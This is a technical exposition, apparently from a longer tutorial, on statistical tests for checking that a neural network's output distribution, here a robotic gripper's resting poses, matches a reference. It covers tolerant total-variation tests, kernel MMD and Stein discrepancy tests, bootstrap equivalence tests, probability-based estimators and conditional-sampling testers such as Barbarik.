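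The concentrated gripper reference from the previous section spreads 99.5% of its probability evenly over 1,000 cells and 0.5% over the other 999,000. The upper bound allows the tester to remove a total probability of ε₂/20, which at ε₂ = 0.1 is exactly the 0.5% on those 999,000 cells. The formula then gives about 3,000 + 25,000 + 5,000 = 33,000 runs for a tolerance of 0.05, compared with 25 million for a uniform reference.

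This is only a rough guide. If the unlikely cells had 0.6% of the probability instead, about 167,000 of them would remain after the removal, and the last term alone would rise to more than 800,000. The matching lower bound removes more probability, so the number of samples needed may not actually rise like this. The proof also covers only tolerances much smaller than ε₂, and 0.05 is well outside that range.

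Learning the component's distribution gives a more definite sample count for this reference. The tester can group all the unlikely cells into one outcome, which leaves 1,001 outcomes. Grouping reduces the ℓ1 distance by at most 0.01, which is twice the reference's probability for those cells. A component at distance 0.1 therefore remains at least 0.09 away, while one within 0.05 stays within 0.05. The tester needs about half a million runs to distinguish these cases by estimated distance, with error rates of around 1%.

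Grouping requires knowing which of the reference's cells are likely. Chakraborty, Fischer and colleagues (2021) show in *Exploring the Gap between Tolerant and Non-tolerant Distribution Testing* that a tester can also learn an unknown distribution without knowing in advance how many cells hold nearly all its probability. The number of samples needed is proportional to the number of those cells. This is useful when the reference is a simulator. Grouping fails for this gripper at the smaller margin, a TV of 0.001, because the unlikely cells together have more probability than the margin.

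### What the worst case leaves open

The lower bounds apply to a test that must work for every possible component, so they don't show that a trained network has errors like those of the patchy or scattered component, or that detecting its actual errors takes millions of runs. If a network drops 20% of objects and the reference drops 10%, the network's TV distance from the reference is at least 0.10. The tester can usually show that this exceeds a margin of 0.05 with about 600 runs, without considering the resting poses. This rejection is valid whatever the network's other errors are. A pass is harder to justify, because small errors in the ungrouped cells could still add up to more than the margin.

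One way to reduce the number of samples needed for a pass is to assume that the error changes gradually from one output to the next. Kania and colleagues work out the tolerant rates for a continuous output in one dimension when any difference beyond the margin is smooth. Without some such assumption, no number of samples is enough for a continuous output. Smoothness lets the tester use wider bins without hiding much of the difference. If the slope of the error is bounded, the bin width can be roughly equal to the distance the tester wants to detect. With one coordinate and a distance of 0.1, an exact-match test then takes on the order of 300 samples, and estimating the distance takes on the order of 1,000.

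The same reasoning allows ten bins for each of the gripper's three coordinates, which gives 1,000 cells instead of a million. With constants of 1 and a tolerance of half the margin, the bounds for the tolerant test become about 7,000 and 28,000 runs, compared with 3,000 for an exact match and 100,000 for learning. The tolerant test still needs more runs than the exact-match test, but it becomes feasible.

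Knowing something about the error doesn't always help this much. In *Identity testing under label mismatch* (2021), the tester knows that the component has the same probabilities as the reference but may have assigned them to the wrong cells, for example because someone misnumbered the gripper's bins. An exact-match test then needs only on the order of log² n samples, or about 200 for a million cells, while a tolerant test still needs nearly n. By contrast, for properties that don't depend on how the cells are labelled, Chakraborty and colleagues proved that tolerance at most squares the sample count, apart from logarithmic factors. Their result covers testing for uniformity but not testing for a match to a particular non-uniform reference.

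The engineers also have to justify smoothness from the network's design, because the coarse test can't detect errors that cancel within a bin.

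## Kernel tests for continuous or structured outputs

Binning counts two resting poses a hundredth of a millimetre apart as different if a bin edge lies between them, but counts two poses at opposite ends of the same bin as equal. Some outputs, such as the whole path of an arm, have no natural bins. Kernel tests avoid bins by scoring the similarity between pairs of outputs.

### Kernels and the maximum mean discrepancy

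A kernel is a symmetric function k(x, y) that gives the similarity of two outputs. It must also be positive definite, which means that the sum of cᵢcⱼk(xᵢ, xⱼ) over all pairs is never negative, whatever the outputs xᵢ and the weights cᵢ. The most common choice is the Gaussian kernel,

$$k(x,y)=\exp\left(-\frac{\|x-y\|^2}{2\sigma^2}\right).$$

The bandwidth σ determines how far apart two outputs can be and still count as similar.

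Gretton, Borgwardt and colleagues (2012), in *A Kernel Two-Sample Test*, compare two distributions by their maximum mean discrepancy, or MMD. If X and X′ are independent outputs of the component, and Y and Y′ are independent outputs of the reference, then

$$\mathrm{MMD}^2=\mathbb{E}\,k(X,X')+\mathbb{E}\,k(Y,Y')-2\,\mathbb{E}\,k(X,Y).$$

If the two distributions are equal, all three averages are equal and the MMD is 0. If they differ, outputs from the same source tend to be more similar to each other than to outputs from the other source.

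The tester estimates the squared MMD by replacing each average in its definition with an average over pairs of samples. Suppose three runs of the component leave the object at 0, 1 and 2 mm along one axis, and three runs of the reference leave it at 3, 4 and 5 mm. With a bandwidth of 1 mm, the similarity is 0.607 for outputs 1 mm apart, 0.135 at 2 mm and 0.011 at 3 mm. The component's three pairs have an average similarity of (0.607 + 0.607 + 0.135)/3 = 0.449, and so do the reference's. The nine pairs of one component output and one reference output average 0.101. The estimate is therefore 0.449 + 0.449 − 2 × 0.101 = 0.696.

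This estimate is unbiased, but it can be negative. If both samples were 0, 1 and 2 mm, it would be −0.37. A biased version also pairs each output with itself. It is never negative, and it is 0 when the two samples are identical.

The name comes from a second definition of MMD. A kernel defines a family of score functions, made by adding up weighted copies of the kernel centred at different points. Each function f has a size ‖f‖, which is large for functions that vary rapidly. MMD is the largest difference between the component's average score and the reference's, over all functions of size at most 1. TV has the same form, but its scores can be any function between 0 and 1, no matter how rapidly it varies. The value at a point t of the function that attains MMD's maximum is proportional to the average similarity of the component's outputs to t minus the same average for the reference, so engineers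 can plot this function to find the poses that the network produces too often.

The formula needs only a similarity score, so it works for any output that has a kernel. For the gripper, the tester can multiply a Gaussian kernel on the two position coordinates by exp(κ(cos(a − b) − 1)), where a and b are the rotation angles and κ sets how fast similarity falls as they differ. Angles of 359° and 1° then count as close, which they wouldn't with bins that start at 0°. Gretton and colleagues tested distributions over graphs, and *Modelling phylogeny in 16S rRNA gene sequencing datasets using string-based kernels* (2022) compares sets of gene sequences. String kernels also apply to text from language models, which a later section covers.

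### The permutation test

The tester still needs a threshold above which an estimate is too large. A permutation test provides one for the null hypothesis that the component equals the reference. Under that hypothesis the labels "component" and "reference" are arbitrary, so the tester can shuffle them repeatedly, recompute the MMD each time and count how often it is at least as large as the original value.

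There are 20 ways to label three of the six outputs above as the component's. The actual labelling and the one that swaps the two samples tie for the largest MMD, so the p-value is 2/20, or 0.1. No data set with three runs each from the component and the reference model can give a smaller p-value, so the test can't reject equality at the 5% level. With four runs from each, there are 70 labellings, and fully separated samples give a p-value of 2/70, about 0.03.

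With larger samples, the tester draws B random labellings and calculates

$$p=\frac{1+\text{number of labellings with an MMD at least as large}}{1+B}.$$

*Bellman Contraction under MMD* (2026) draws 2,000 labellings for two samples of 70. *Computational-Statistical Trade-off in Kernel Two-Sample Testing with Random Fourier Features* (2024) explains that the limit on the Type I error holds at any sample size, even when the test uses only a random selection of labellings. Two of the thresholds that Gretton and colleagues propose also hold at any sample size, but they come from worst-case bounds. With 100 runs a side and a kernel no larger than 1, the better of the two rejects equality only if the biased MMD estimate reaches 0.49. For comparison, the largest possible MMD for a Gaussian kernel is 1.41. Their third threshold, which comes from resampling the pooled data, is more sensitive, but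 they justify it only for large samples.

Computing time can become the main limitation. With 10,000 runs per side, there are about 200 million pairs, and a permutation test must sum over them again for each relabelling. *A Permutation-free Kernel Two-Sample Test* (2022) changes the statistic so that its threshold comes from a normal distribution. This test runs hundreds of times faster but loses about a factor of √2 in power.

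### Kernel Stein discrepancy

If the reference density has a formula, the tester can use the kernel Stein discrepancy (KSD) without sampling from the reference. KSD needs only the component's outputs and the gradient of the reference's log density, s(x) = ∇ log p(x). The formula can leave out an unknown constant factor, as when a physics model gives only an energy function, because the constant disappears from the gradient.

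KSD relies on an identity due to the statistician Charles Stein. For a smooth function f in one dimension, the average of s(x)f(x) + f′(x) is zero when x comes from the reference. Under another distribution the average is usually not zero, and KSD is the largest absolute value it takes over functions of size at most 1. Liu and Gandy give the squared KSD as an average over pairs of the component's outputs, in which a new kernel u replaces k. For a standard normal reference, s(x) = −x. With a Gaussian kernel of bandwidth 1, the new kernel works out as

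$$u(x,x')=k(x,x')\big(1+xx'-2(x-x')^2\big).$$

Suppose the component outputs −1, 0 and 1, which are plausible draws from a standard normal. Averaging u over all nine ordered pairs, including each output with itself, gives 0.045, so the KSD estimate is 0.21. For outputs of 1, 2 and 3, the average is 2.58 and the KSD estimate is 1.61.

The reference density has to be positive everywhere and differentiable, so KSD can't be used with a reference that rules out some poses entirely. KSD can also miss errors in how often outputs fall in each of several well-separated clusters, which matters for the gripper. Suppose the resting poses form two clusters, upright and on one side, whose centres are ten standard deviations apart. The reference puts 90% of objects in the upright cluster and the component puts 50% there, so their TV is 0.4. The gradient of the log density depends on the shape of each cluster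 and hardly at all on its weight, except in the gap between clusters, where almost no outputs fall. The KSD is therefore below 0.00001 for any kernel no larger than 1, and no practical number of runs would reveal the difference. An MMD test with samples from the reference would detect it easily.

### Which differences a kernel detects

The kernel determines which differences between distributions the MMD measures. If k(x, y) = 1 when two outputs are in the same cell and 0 otherwise, the squared MMD is the sum of the squared differences in cell probability, and for a uniform reference the test amounts to the coincidence count described earlier. The kernel k(x, y) = xy compares only means. As Gretton and colleagues note, a polynomial kernel of degree two can't distinguish distributions with the same mean and variance. The Gaussian kernel is characteristic, which means that its MMD is zero only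 when the distributions are equal.

Even with a characteristic kernel, a particular difference can produce an MMD too small to detect. If the bandwidth is much larger than the spread of the outputs, the MMD is roughly the difference in means divided by the bandwidth, and differences in spread or shape have almost no effect. In the six-output example, a bandwidth of 100 mm gives an MMD of about 3/100, or 0.03. If the bandwidth is much smaller than the distance between outputs, every pair has a similarity near 0 and the estimate is mostly noise.

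*Bellman Contraction under MMD* points out that MMD values from different kernels are not comparable, so it compares kernels by the power of their permutation tests. A margin of 0.1 is meaningful only if the engineers also fix the kernel and its bandwidth, because a developer could bring almost any component within that margin by widening the bandwidth.

A common default is to set the bandwidth to the median distance between the pooled outputs, as Liu and Gandy do in their experiments. This default suits differences about as wide as the whole distribution. If the gripper scatters objects across a 300 mm tray, the median might be 100 mm, and a 1 mm error in where objects touch the tray's edge would have little effect on the MMD.

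Trying several bandwidths raises the error rate unless the tester accounts for it. Ten separate tests at the 5% level give a matching component a 40% chance of at least one rejection if they are independent, and the chance can reach 50% if they are not. There are two standard remedies:

- **Splitting the data.** The tester chooses the kernel on one half of the runs and tests on the other half. The second half is independent of the choice, so the error limit still holds, but only half the runs contribute to the verdict.
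- **Aggregating over kernels.** The tester computes the MMD for every kernel, ranks each value among the values from shuffled labels, and takes the most extreme rank as the test statistic. To find its threshold, the tester repeats the whole procedure on each shuffled data set. All the runs contribute, and the permutation argument still applies because it works for any statistic.

Liu and Gandy cite two published kernel tests. *Learning Deep Kernels for Non-Parametric Two-Sample Tests* (2020) trains a neural network to supply the kernel, and *MMD Aggregated Two-Sample Test* (2023), known as MMDAgg, combines many kernels.

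An equivalence test can require the component to pass with every kernel on a list fixed in advance. This needs no correction for multiple testing, because a component that should fail for one kernel has at most a 5% chance of passing with that kernel, and so at most a 5% chance of passing with all of them. Schuirmann's two one-sided tests need no correction for the same reason. Reporting only the kernel that gave a pass would not be valid.

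### What a bound on MMD guarantees

The engineers' proof needs a bound on TV, so the relation between MMD and TV matters. A large MMD always implies a large TV. To see this, let P be the component's distribution and Q the reference's. Where P gives more probability than Q, the surplus adds up to TV(P, Q), and elsewhere the shortfall adds up to the same amount. Dividing the surplus and the shortfall by TV(P, Q) gives two distributions, A and B, with P − Q = TV(P, Q) × (A − B). The squared MMD depends on P and Q only through the square of their difference, so for a kernel with values between 0 and K,

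$$\mathrm{MMD}(P,Q)=\mathrm{TV}(P,Q)\,\mathrm{MMD}(A,B)\le\sqrt{2K}\;\mathrm{TV}(P,Q).$$

The inequality holds because the first two averages in MMD²(A, B) are at most K and the subtracted average is at least 0. For a Gaussian kernel, K = 1, so an MMD above 0.1 implies a TV above 0.07. *Which Spaces can be Embedded in Reproducing Kernel Hilbert Spaces?* (2023) makes the same point for bounded kernels in general. An MMD test can therefore validly show that a component fails a TV margin.

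A small MMD doesn't imply a small TV. Suppose the reference is uniform on the interval from 0 to 1, and the component has density 1 + sin(2πjx) for a whole number j. Half the average of |sin(2πjx)| is 1/π, so the TV is 0.318 for every j. The MMD shrinks as the waves get narrower. For a Gaussian kernel with a bandwidth of 0.1, the values are:

| Number of waves, j | TV | MMD |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.318 | 0.32 |
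| 10 | 0.318 | 0.023 |
| 100 | 0.318 | 0.0023 |

When a wave is much narrower than the bandwidth, its peaks and troughs cancel in every average similarity, and almost all the remaining MMD comes from the two ends of the interval. *Hilbert space embeddings and metrics on probability measures* (2009) proves that different distributions can have an arbitrarily small MMD under quite general conditions. The scores that would reveal the difference vary so rapidly that their size under the kernel is very large.

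The gap between TV and MMD can be even wider. In a construction from Gretton and colleagues, a component stores a million outputs of the simulator and replays one at random each time. If the outputs are continuous, its TV from the simulator is 1, the maximum, but its MMD is only about 0.001. There is about a 61% chance that 1,000 runs contain no repeats, and in that case they look exactly like 1,000 fresh runs of the simulator, so no test can reliably detect the component from so few runs. Such a component would be good enough for most uses, so TV is too strict here, as it was for a component that always misses by a millimetre.

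A bound on MMD still limits some probabilities. For any score f in the kernel's family, the averages under the component and the reference differ by at most ‖f‖ × MMD. A copy of the Gaussian kernel centred on a hazard, such as a heating element next to the tray, has size 1. Within half a bandwidth of the hazard its value is at least e^(−1/8), or 0.88. Therefore

$$\Pr(\text{component lands within }\sigma/2\text{ of the hazard})\le 1.14\,\big(\mathbb{E}\,k(Y,\text{hazard})+\mathrm{MMD}\big),$$

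where Y is an output of the reference. If the reference never comes near the hazard, the probability is at most about 1.14 times the MMD. The same bound holds for every possible location of the hazard, including ones that nobody listed. It doesn't hold for an event with a complicated shape, or for one whose boundary the reference's outputs often come close to.

The number of runs needed to bound the MMD doesn't depend on the number of cells or coordinates. Gretton and colleagues prove that, with m runs each of the component and the reference model and a kernel between 0 and 1, the biased estimate differs from the true MMD by at most 4/√m + ε, except with probability at most 2exp(−ε²m/4). For 95% confidence, ε is 2√(ln 40)/√m, or 3.84/√m, so the total error is at most 7.84/√m. Keeping the error within 0.1 therefore requires 6,149 runs of each.

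By comparison, a tolerant TV test over a million cells needed millions of runs. The MMD bound needs fewer because it gives a weaker guarantee. For example, a component that throws the object across the room 7% of the time, and otherwise matches the reference, has an MMD of at most 0.1. Reducing the error to 0.001, the scale of the margin for ten grasps, requires about 61 million runs per side by this formula.

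### Smooth differences

The waves in the table are a problem only if a network could produce them. As the previous section showed, a bound on the slope of the error lets the tester use wider bins. A bound on its s-th derivatives allows a bin width h on the order of ε^(1/s), because a difference of height ε that changes sign over a width h has an s-th derivative on the order of ε/h^s. In d coordinates this gives ε^(−d/s) bins, and the exact-match formula from earlier, √n/ε² for n cells, becomes

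$$m\approx\varepsilon^{-2-d/(2s)}.$$

The table shows the result for ε = 0.1, with every constant set to 1.

| Coordinates | One bounded derivative | Two bounded derivatives |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 320 | 180 |
| 3 | 3,200 | 560 |
| 6 | 100,000 | 3,200 |

The minimax rate is the smallest count that works against the worst difference of this kind. Kernel tests can reach it if the bandwidth is close to h. MMDAgg is designed for the realistic case where s is unknown. It combines many bandwidths and still comes within a very slowly growing factor of the minimax rate. A permutation test can also be optimal when the tester measures the difference by MMD itself. *Comparing a Large Number of Multivariate Distributions* (2019) proves this for a test of whether many samples all come from the same distribution, assuming bounded kernels and regularity conditions. In its simulations, the test did well when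 only a few of the distributions differed, as might happen with one bad network among many retrained copies.

These results cover exact-match tests, so a pass supports closeness only if the tester drew enough runs and the smoothness assumption holds. A trained network may well be smooth on average but have a sharp jump where the gripper's fingers make or lose contact. Engineers who rely on this table have to rule out such a jump or use separate bins for its two sides.

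### The normal equivalence test

Liu and Gandy express the margin θ of their equivalence tests in MMD or KSD. Their first test uses a normal approximation. With n runs of the component, m of the reference and N = n + m in total, the tester calculates

$$S=\frac{\sqrt N\,\big(\widehat{\mathrm{MMD}}^2-\theta^2\big)}{\hat\sigma}$$

and passes the component if S is below −1.645, the point that leaves 5% in the lower tail of a normal distribution. Here the estimate is the biased one, and σ̂ estimates the standard deviation of √N times the squared estimate, from the effect of each run on the result. The KSD version is the same with n in place of N. It extends a test by Chen and colleagues (2023), which requires equal numbers of runs on each side.

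The normal approximation is good when the true distance is well above zero and there are many runs. But when the distributions are equal, the squared estimate shrinks in proportion to 1/N instead of 1/√N, and its distribution is no longer normal. If the margin is small, a component right at the margin is nearly in this situation. The estimate of σ can also be too low. Both problems make false passes more common.

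A simplified case shows how large the effect can be. It uses the kernel k(x, y) = xy, for which the distance is the difference in means, and a reference whose mean is known. The component's outputs have a standard deviation of 1, and the tester makes 200 runs. The table gives the probability that a component exactly at the margin passes, which should be at most 5%, and the probability that a perfect one passes. The last two columns are for Liu and Gandy's bootstrap test, described below.

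| Margin | Normal test, at margin | Normal test, perfect | Bootstrap test, at margin | Bootstrap test, perfect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 16% | 40% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.2 | 11% | 90% | 2.5% | 61% |
| 0.3 | 9% | 99.6% | 2.5% | 98% |
| 0.6 | 7% | 100% | 2.5% | 100% |

At a margin of 0.1, the normal test passes bad components more than three times as often as it should.

### The bootstrap equivalence test

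Liu and Gandy's second test relies on the triangle inequality, which says that going from one distribution to another by way of the samples can't be shorter than going directly. If Pₙ is the distribution of the component's observed outputs and Qₘ that of the reference's, then

$$\mathrm{MMD}(P,Q)\le \mathrm{MMD}(P_n,Q_m)+\big[\mathrm{MMD}(P,P_n)+\mathrm{MMD}(Q_m,Q)\big].$$

The tester can calculate the first term on the right. The bracket contains the sampling errors on the two sides, which are unknown, but the tester can estimate how large they are likely to be:

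1. Draw n outputs at random, with replacement, from the component's n outputs, and calculate the MMD between this resample and the original sample.
2. Do the same for the reference's m outputs, and add the two MMDs.
3. Repeat many times and find the value η that 95% of the sums fall below.
4. Pass the component if MMD(Pₙ, Qₘ) + η is less than θ.

This is the upper-confidence-bound rule from earlier, applied to whole distributions. If the true MMD is at least θ, a false pass requires the two sampling errors to add up to more than η, which happens about 5% of the time. False passes are less frequent than that in practice because the triangle inequality is rarely an equality. The KSD version has only one sampling error because it uses the reference's formula instead of samples from it.

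With 6,149 runs a side and a kernel no larger than 1, η is at most about 0.03, whereas the worst-case formula allows 0.1 for the error. A perfect component would typically get an upper bound of about 0.05 or lower. This bound shrinks in proportion to 1/√m, so lowering it to 0.001 would take about 15 million runs a side. The sum would then cover more than 10¹⁴ pairs, so the tester would also need a faster approximation to the MMD.

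Liu and Gandy's rule for computing a margin from the data, mentioned earlier, is

$$\theta=\theta'+\eta_{0.95}+\eta_{0.80},$$

where η₀.₉₅ and η₀.₈₀ are the 95% and 80% points of the summed sampling errors. A component within θ′ of the reference then has at least an 80% chance of passing, apart from errors in the bootstrap itself. Such a margin doesn't show that a component is safe, and it has another drawback if θ′ is zero, as in most of their experiments. Both η terms shrink towards zero as the number of runs grows, so every component that isn't identical to the reference eventually fails. The equivalence test then has the same fault with large samples as an exact-match test. Liu and Gandy acknowledge that the margin needs a clearer interpretation.

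### Experiments and limits

Liu and Gandy ran each experiment 100 times at the 5% level. In the first, the data came from a standard normal distribution and the reference was a normal distribution with a shifted mean. They set the margin to the KSD at a shift of 0.3. For data exactly at the margin, the normal test, unlike the bootstrap test, passed too often even with moderately large samples. With 200 samples and margins corresponding to shifts of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.6, the normal test had more power at every margin, but its error rate exceeded 5% near the margin, most severely when the margin was small. The table above shows the same pattern.

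They then chose margins by the power rule, aiming for 80% power. The bootstrap KSD test reached this target for identical distributions at every sample size. The bootstrap MMD test passed identical distributions nearly every time, because its two triangle inequalities make the calculated margin larger than necessary.

The second experiment used a restricted Boltzmann machine, a neural network that defines a probability density, with 50 visible and 10 hidden variables. The density's normalising constant is hard to compute, but the density's gradient has a simple formula, so the model suits KSD. Liu and Gandy drew 500 samples from a copy with noise added to one set of parameters. Both tests' error rates stayed within their limit. With no noise, the bootstrap test passed slightly more than 80% of the time and the normal test passed every time.

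The third experiment used 784-pixel images of handwritten digits. The reference was images of the digit 1, and the data mixed in a growing share of 3s. The normal MMD test again had poor error control, while the bootstrap test kept its error rate within the limit and still passed mixtures with few 3s. With 100 repetitions, a test with a true error rate of 5% can easily produce one to nine false passes, so these experiments can reveal a large excess of errors but not a small one.

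The guarantees for both tests are asymptotic and pointwise. For any one component at or beyond the margin, the chance of a pass settles at or below 5% as the number of runs grows, but the number of runs needed may depend on the component, so a tester can't tell whether 1,000 is enough. Suppose the reference is a standard normal, and the component matches it except that one output in 10,000 lands 10,000 standard deviations away. With the Gaussian kernel used earlier, the component's KSD is about 1, so it should fail if the margin is 0.5. But there is a 90% chance that the rare output won't appear in 1,000 runs, and the bootstrap test would then almost certainly pass the component. Liu and Gandy say that a uniform guarantee, which covers all components at once, would be better, and that most work on equivalence testing proves only the pointwise kind.

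For MMD with a bounded kernel, Gretton and colleagues' deviation bound gives a uniform guarantee, meaning that the error limit holds for every component and every sample size. The tester passes the component if the biased estimate plus an allowance of 7.84/√m is less than the margin θ. With 6,149 runs per side, the estimate must be at least 0.1 below θ. This allowance is about three times as large as η, so getting it down to the same size takes roughly ten times as many runs. For safety work, the stronger guarantee may well justify the extra runs.

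### Robust tests

Liu and Gandy point out that a robust KSD test from 2025, whose null hypothesis is that the distance is at most θ, uses the same bootstrap threshold as their equivalence test, with the sign reversed. Let γ be that threshold. The tester can therefore get three verdicts from one calculation:

- If the estimated KSD plus γ is below θ, the component passes.
- If the estimate minus γ is above θ, the component fails.
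- Otherwise the data don't settle the matter, and the tester needs more runs.

Another type of wider null hypothesis is useful when the engineers aren't sure of the reference. For example, they might have versions of the physics model for three friction coefficients and not know which applies. In *Credal Two-Sample Tests of Epistemic Uncertainty*, Chau, Schrab and colleagues (2025) test whether a distribution equals some weighted mixture of several others. They use part of the data to find the weights that bring the mixture closest and the rest for a permutation test against that mixture. A fixed 50:50 split can produce too many false rejections, because errors in the weights look like real differences once the test has enough data to detect them. They therefore adjust the split so that these errors shrink fast enough as the test gains power. A pass again means only that the test found no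 difference. The network can also pass by matching any blend of the three friction models, so the engineers' proof has to hold for every blend.

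## Ways to need fewer samples

The run counts in the millions and billions all assume that the tester sees only samples. The owner of a neural network can often do more, such as compute the probability of a given output or force part of an output to a chosen value. Such access can greatly reduce the number of runs needed, but each kind depends on an assumption that a given network may not meet. Distances from here on are TV distances again.

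### Estimating TV from probabilities

Suppose the tester can look up two numbers for any output y: the probability P(y) under the component and the probability Q(y) under the reference. TV is the total surplus of P over Q, and the surplus can be written as an average over the component's own outputs:

$$\mathrm{TV}(P,Q)=\sum_{y:\,P(y)>Q(y)}\big(P(y)-Q(y)\big)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim P}\,\max\left(0,\;1-\frac{Q(y)}{P(y)}\right).$$

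The second step multiplies and divides each term by P(y). Dividing is safe because an output with P(y) = 0 never appears in a run. The tester therefore runs the component, looks up both probabilities for each output, scores the run as max(0, 1 − Q(y)/P(y)), and averages the scores.

In the three-outcome example from the first section, the component leaves the object upright with probability 0.60, on its side with 0.25 and outside the tray with 0.15, while the reference gives 0.70, 0.20 and 0.10. An upright object scores 0, one on its side scores 1 − 0.20/0.25 = 0.2, and one outside the tray scores 1 − 0.10/0.15 = 1/3. The average score is 0.25 × 0.2 + 0.15 × 1/3 = 0.10, which equals the TV.

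Canonne and Rubinfeld (2014), in *Testing probability distributions underlying aggregated data*, use this formula to estimate distances. Every score lies between 0 and 1, so Hoeffding's inequality limits the error of the average over m runs:

$$\Pr\big(|\text{average}-\mathrm{TV}|\ge t\big)\le 2e^{-2mt^2}.$$

For t = 0.05, the right-hand side falls to 0.05 when m reaches ln(40)/0.005, or 738 runs. An equivalence test needs only the upper bound, which takes 600 runs. The number of cells n doesn't appear in the formula, so 738 runs are enough for any number of cells, or for a continuous output with densities in place of probabilities.

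Canonne and Rubinfeld show that a tolerant test with this access needs on the order of 1/(ε₂ − ε₁)² samples, and that no such test can improve on that order. An exact-match test needs only on the order of 1/ε. If the component is at distance ε from the reference, each sample has probability at least ε of being an output y where P(y) exceeds Q(y), and one such output proves that the two differ. A trained network would almost certainly fail an exact-match test within its first few runs, so estimating the distance is more useful.

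Hoeffding's inequality requires more runs than necessary when the margin is small. By the formula above, estimating TV to within 0.0005 would take 7.4 million runs. The tester can use far fewer by tossing a simulated coin after each run that lands heads with probability equal to that run's score. The overall probability of heads is then exactly the TV, so the problem is the same as testing a drop rate. At the margin of 0.001 derived for ten grasps, about 33,000 runs give a component with a TV of 0.0005 a 95% chance of passing and one with a TV of 0.001 at most a 5% chance. A tolerant test that uses only samples needs billions of them.

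The tester can also average max(0, 1 − P(y)/Q(y)) over outputs of the reference. This gives the same TV without sampling from the component, as long as the component's probabilities are available.

### Which networks have usable probabilities

Many networks compute the probabilities they sample from. Some output a list of probabilities, one for each cell, and others output the mean and spread of a normal distribution. An autoregressive network, such as a language model, generates its output one piece at a time and gives a probability for each piece. The product of these probabilities is the probability of the whole output. A normalising flow, which turns simple noise into an output through a chain of invertible steps, also has an exact density. A deterministic network has only one output y, so P(y) is 1 and a single run gives the TV as 1 − Q(y).

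Other generators turn random noise into an output through steps that can't be inverted. Many different noise values may lead to the same output, and adding up their probabilities is usually infeasible. A variational autoencoder has this problem, so engineers compute a lower bound on P(y) instead. A tester can't use that bound to pass a component, because underestimating P(y) makes the ratio Q(y)/P(y) too large and the score too small, so the estimated distance is too low.

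The reference also needs a formula, which many physics simulators lack. Engineers with only a simulator can estimate its table of probabilities once and reuse it for every version of the network. For a million cells, about 100 million simulator runs reduce the table's average error to a TV distance of 0.05 or less. By the triangle inequality, the table's error must be added to the estimated distance. The runs take a lot of computation for one grasp setting, but they require only the simulator.

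### When the stated probabilities are wrong

The formula assumes that the component draws its outputs from the probabilities it reports. Canonne and Rubinfeld prove that small relative errors in these probabilities have little effect on the estimate. If every stated probability is within 1% of the true one, the estimated TV changes by at most 0.01.

Larger mismatches are easy to create by accident. Software that runs language models often discards unlikely words after the network has computed its probabilities. Suppose the gripper network's software discards the least likely poses, with a total probability of 5%, and rescales the rest. If the network's original probabilities match the reference exactly, every run scores 0 and the estimated TV is 0, but the true TV is 0.05 because the reference gives 5% to poses that the component can no longer produce. Averaging over the reference's outputs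 also gives 0, so comparing the two estimates wouldn't reveal the mistake. The tester has to compute the probabilities after the discarding step, from the same code that produces the outputs.

If the tester can't inspect the code, it has to test the outputs against the stated table. This is identity testing, which takes on the order of √n/ε² samples, far fewer than a tolerant test. Computer scientists study this kind of arrangement as an interactive proof, in which a powerful but untrusted prover makes a claim and a verifier with few resources checks it. *Testing Distributions Against Bounded Distinguishers* (Bun, Desai and Ferreira Pinto, 2026) gives such a protocol for machine learning. The prover sends a prediction rule and a full description of the data's distribution. The verifier first checks by computation that no rule in the permitted class does better under that description. It then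 uses an identity test to compare the description with its own samples, and keeps the rule only if both checks succeed.

Their protocol certifies prediction rules, not the closeness of two distributions, but the same two steps work for the gripper. The developer sends a table P′ that supposedly lists the network's probabilities. The tester calculates TV(P′, Q) exactly, without any runs, and then tests the network's outputs against P′. Suppose TV(P′, Q) is 0.02 and the margin is 0.05. An identity test that usually rejects at a TV of 0.03 or more is then enough, because by the triangle inequality, a network within 0.03 of P′ is within 0.02 + 0.03 = 0.05 of the reference. With constants of 1, this takes about 280,000 runs. A tolerant test with distances 0.02 and 0.05 takes between 1.3 and 16 million.

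A developer gains nothing by sending a table that makes the network look better than it is, because the network's outputs won't match it. Even an honest developer's table must be very accurate, since an identity test may reject small errors. Estimating the table by running the network could take about 10¹² runs, so the protocol is practical only if the developer can compute the probabilities directly from the network. It suits a developer who has the weights and wants to keep them secret.

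### Conditional sampling

Some differences are hard to detect only because each cell comes up so rarely. The scattered component from the section on tolerant tests raises half the cells' probabilities by 10% and lowers the rest by 10%, but any two cells together receive only about two runs in a million. If the tester can restrict the outputs to a chosen set S, each output y in S appears with probability P(y)/P(S). When S contains one raised and one lowered cell, the uniform reference divides its outputs 50:50 and the component divides them 55:45. About 1,100 restricted samples tell these apart with error rates of 5%, however many other cells there are.

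Researchers have used this idea to test constrained samplers, which are programs that return a random solution to a logical formula over yes-or-no variables. The solution is drawn either uniformly or in proportion to given weights. A formula can have more than 2⁷⁰ solutions, too many for ordinary sampling tests. Exact samplers are slow, so people use faster ones that may not be guaranteed to sample from the correct distribution.

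Barbarik, which Chakraborty and Meel published in 2019, tests whether such a sampler is uniform, with a number of samples that doesn't depend on the number of solutions. Meel, Pote and Chakraborty (2020), in *On Testing of Samplers*, extended it to weighted distributions. Their tester, Barbarik2, repeats these steps:

1. Draw one solution from the sampler under test and one from a slow but trusted sampler. If the first sampler is far from correct, its solution is likely to be one it produces too often, and the trusted sampler's solution one it produces too rarely.
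2. Write a new formula whose only solutions are these two, apart from some extra variables that disguise it.
3. Run the sampler under test on the new formula many times, and reject it if the first solution appears too often compared with the known weights.

The method restricts the sampler's output only indirectly, through a new formula. It therefore assumes that the sampler chooses between the two solutions in the same proportion on the new formula as on the original, a property called subquery consistency. Meel and colleagues say that nobody knows how to test this assumption. If it is false, a nearly correct sampler still usually passes, but a bad one is no longer guaranteed to fail, so users could end up relying on a bad sampler.

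The Barbarik2 experiments used 72 benchmark formulas. One sampler, wUniGen, comes with a proof that it is close to correct, and it passed on all 35 formulas it could handle. Of the two without such proofs, wQuicksampler failed on 68 formulas and wSTS on 62. In the reported results, rejections took about 4,000 to 100,000 samples. These rejections are good evidence that the method can find faults, but a pass was weak evidence of closeness because the tester had to reject only samplers at a TV of 0.8 or more, with a 20% chance of error. Lowering that distance to 0.05 would multiply the main term in the sample bound by at least 16,000. A pass also depends on the trusted sampler, and *Testing Uniform Random Samplers* (2025) points out that Barbarik's results are unreliable if that sampler isn't uniform.

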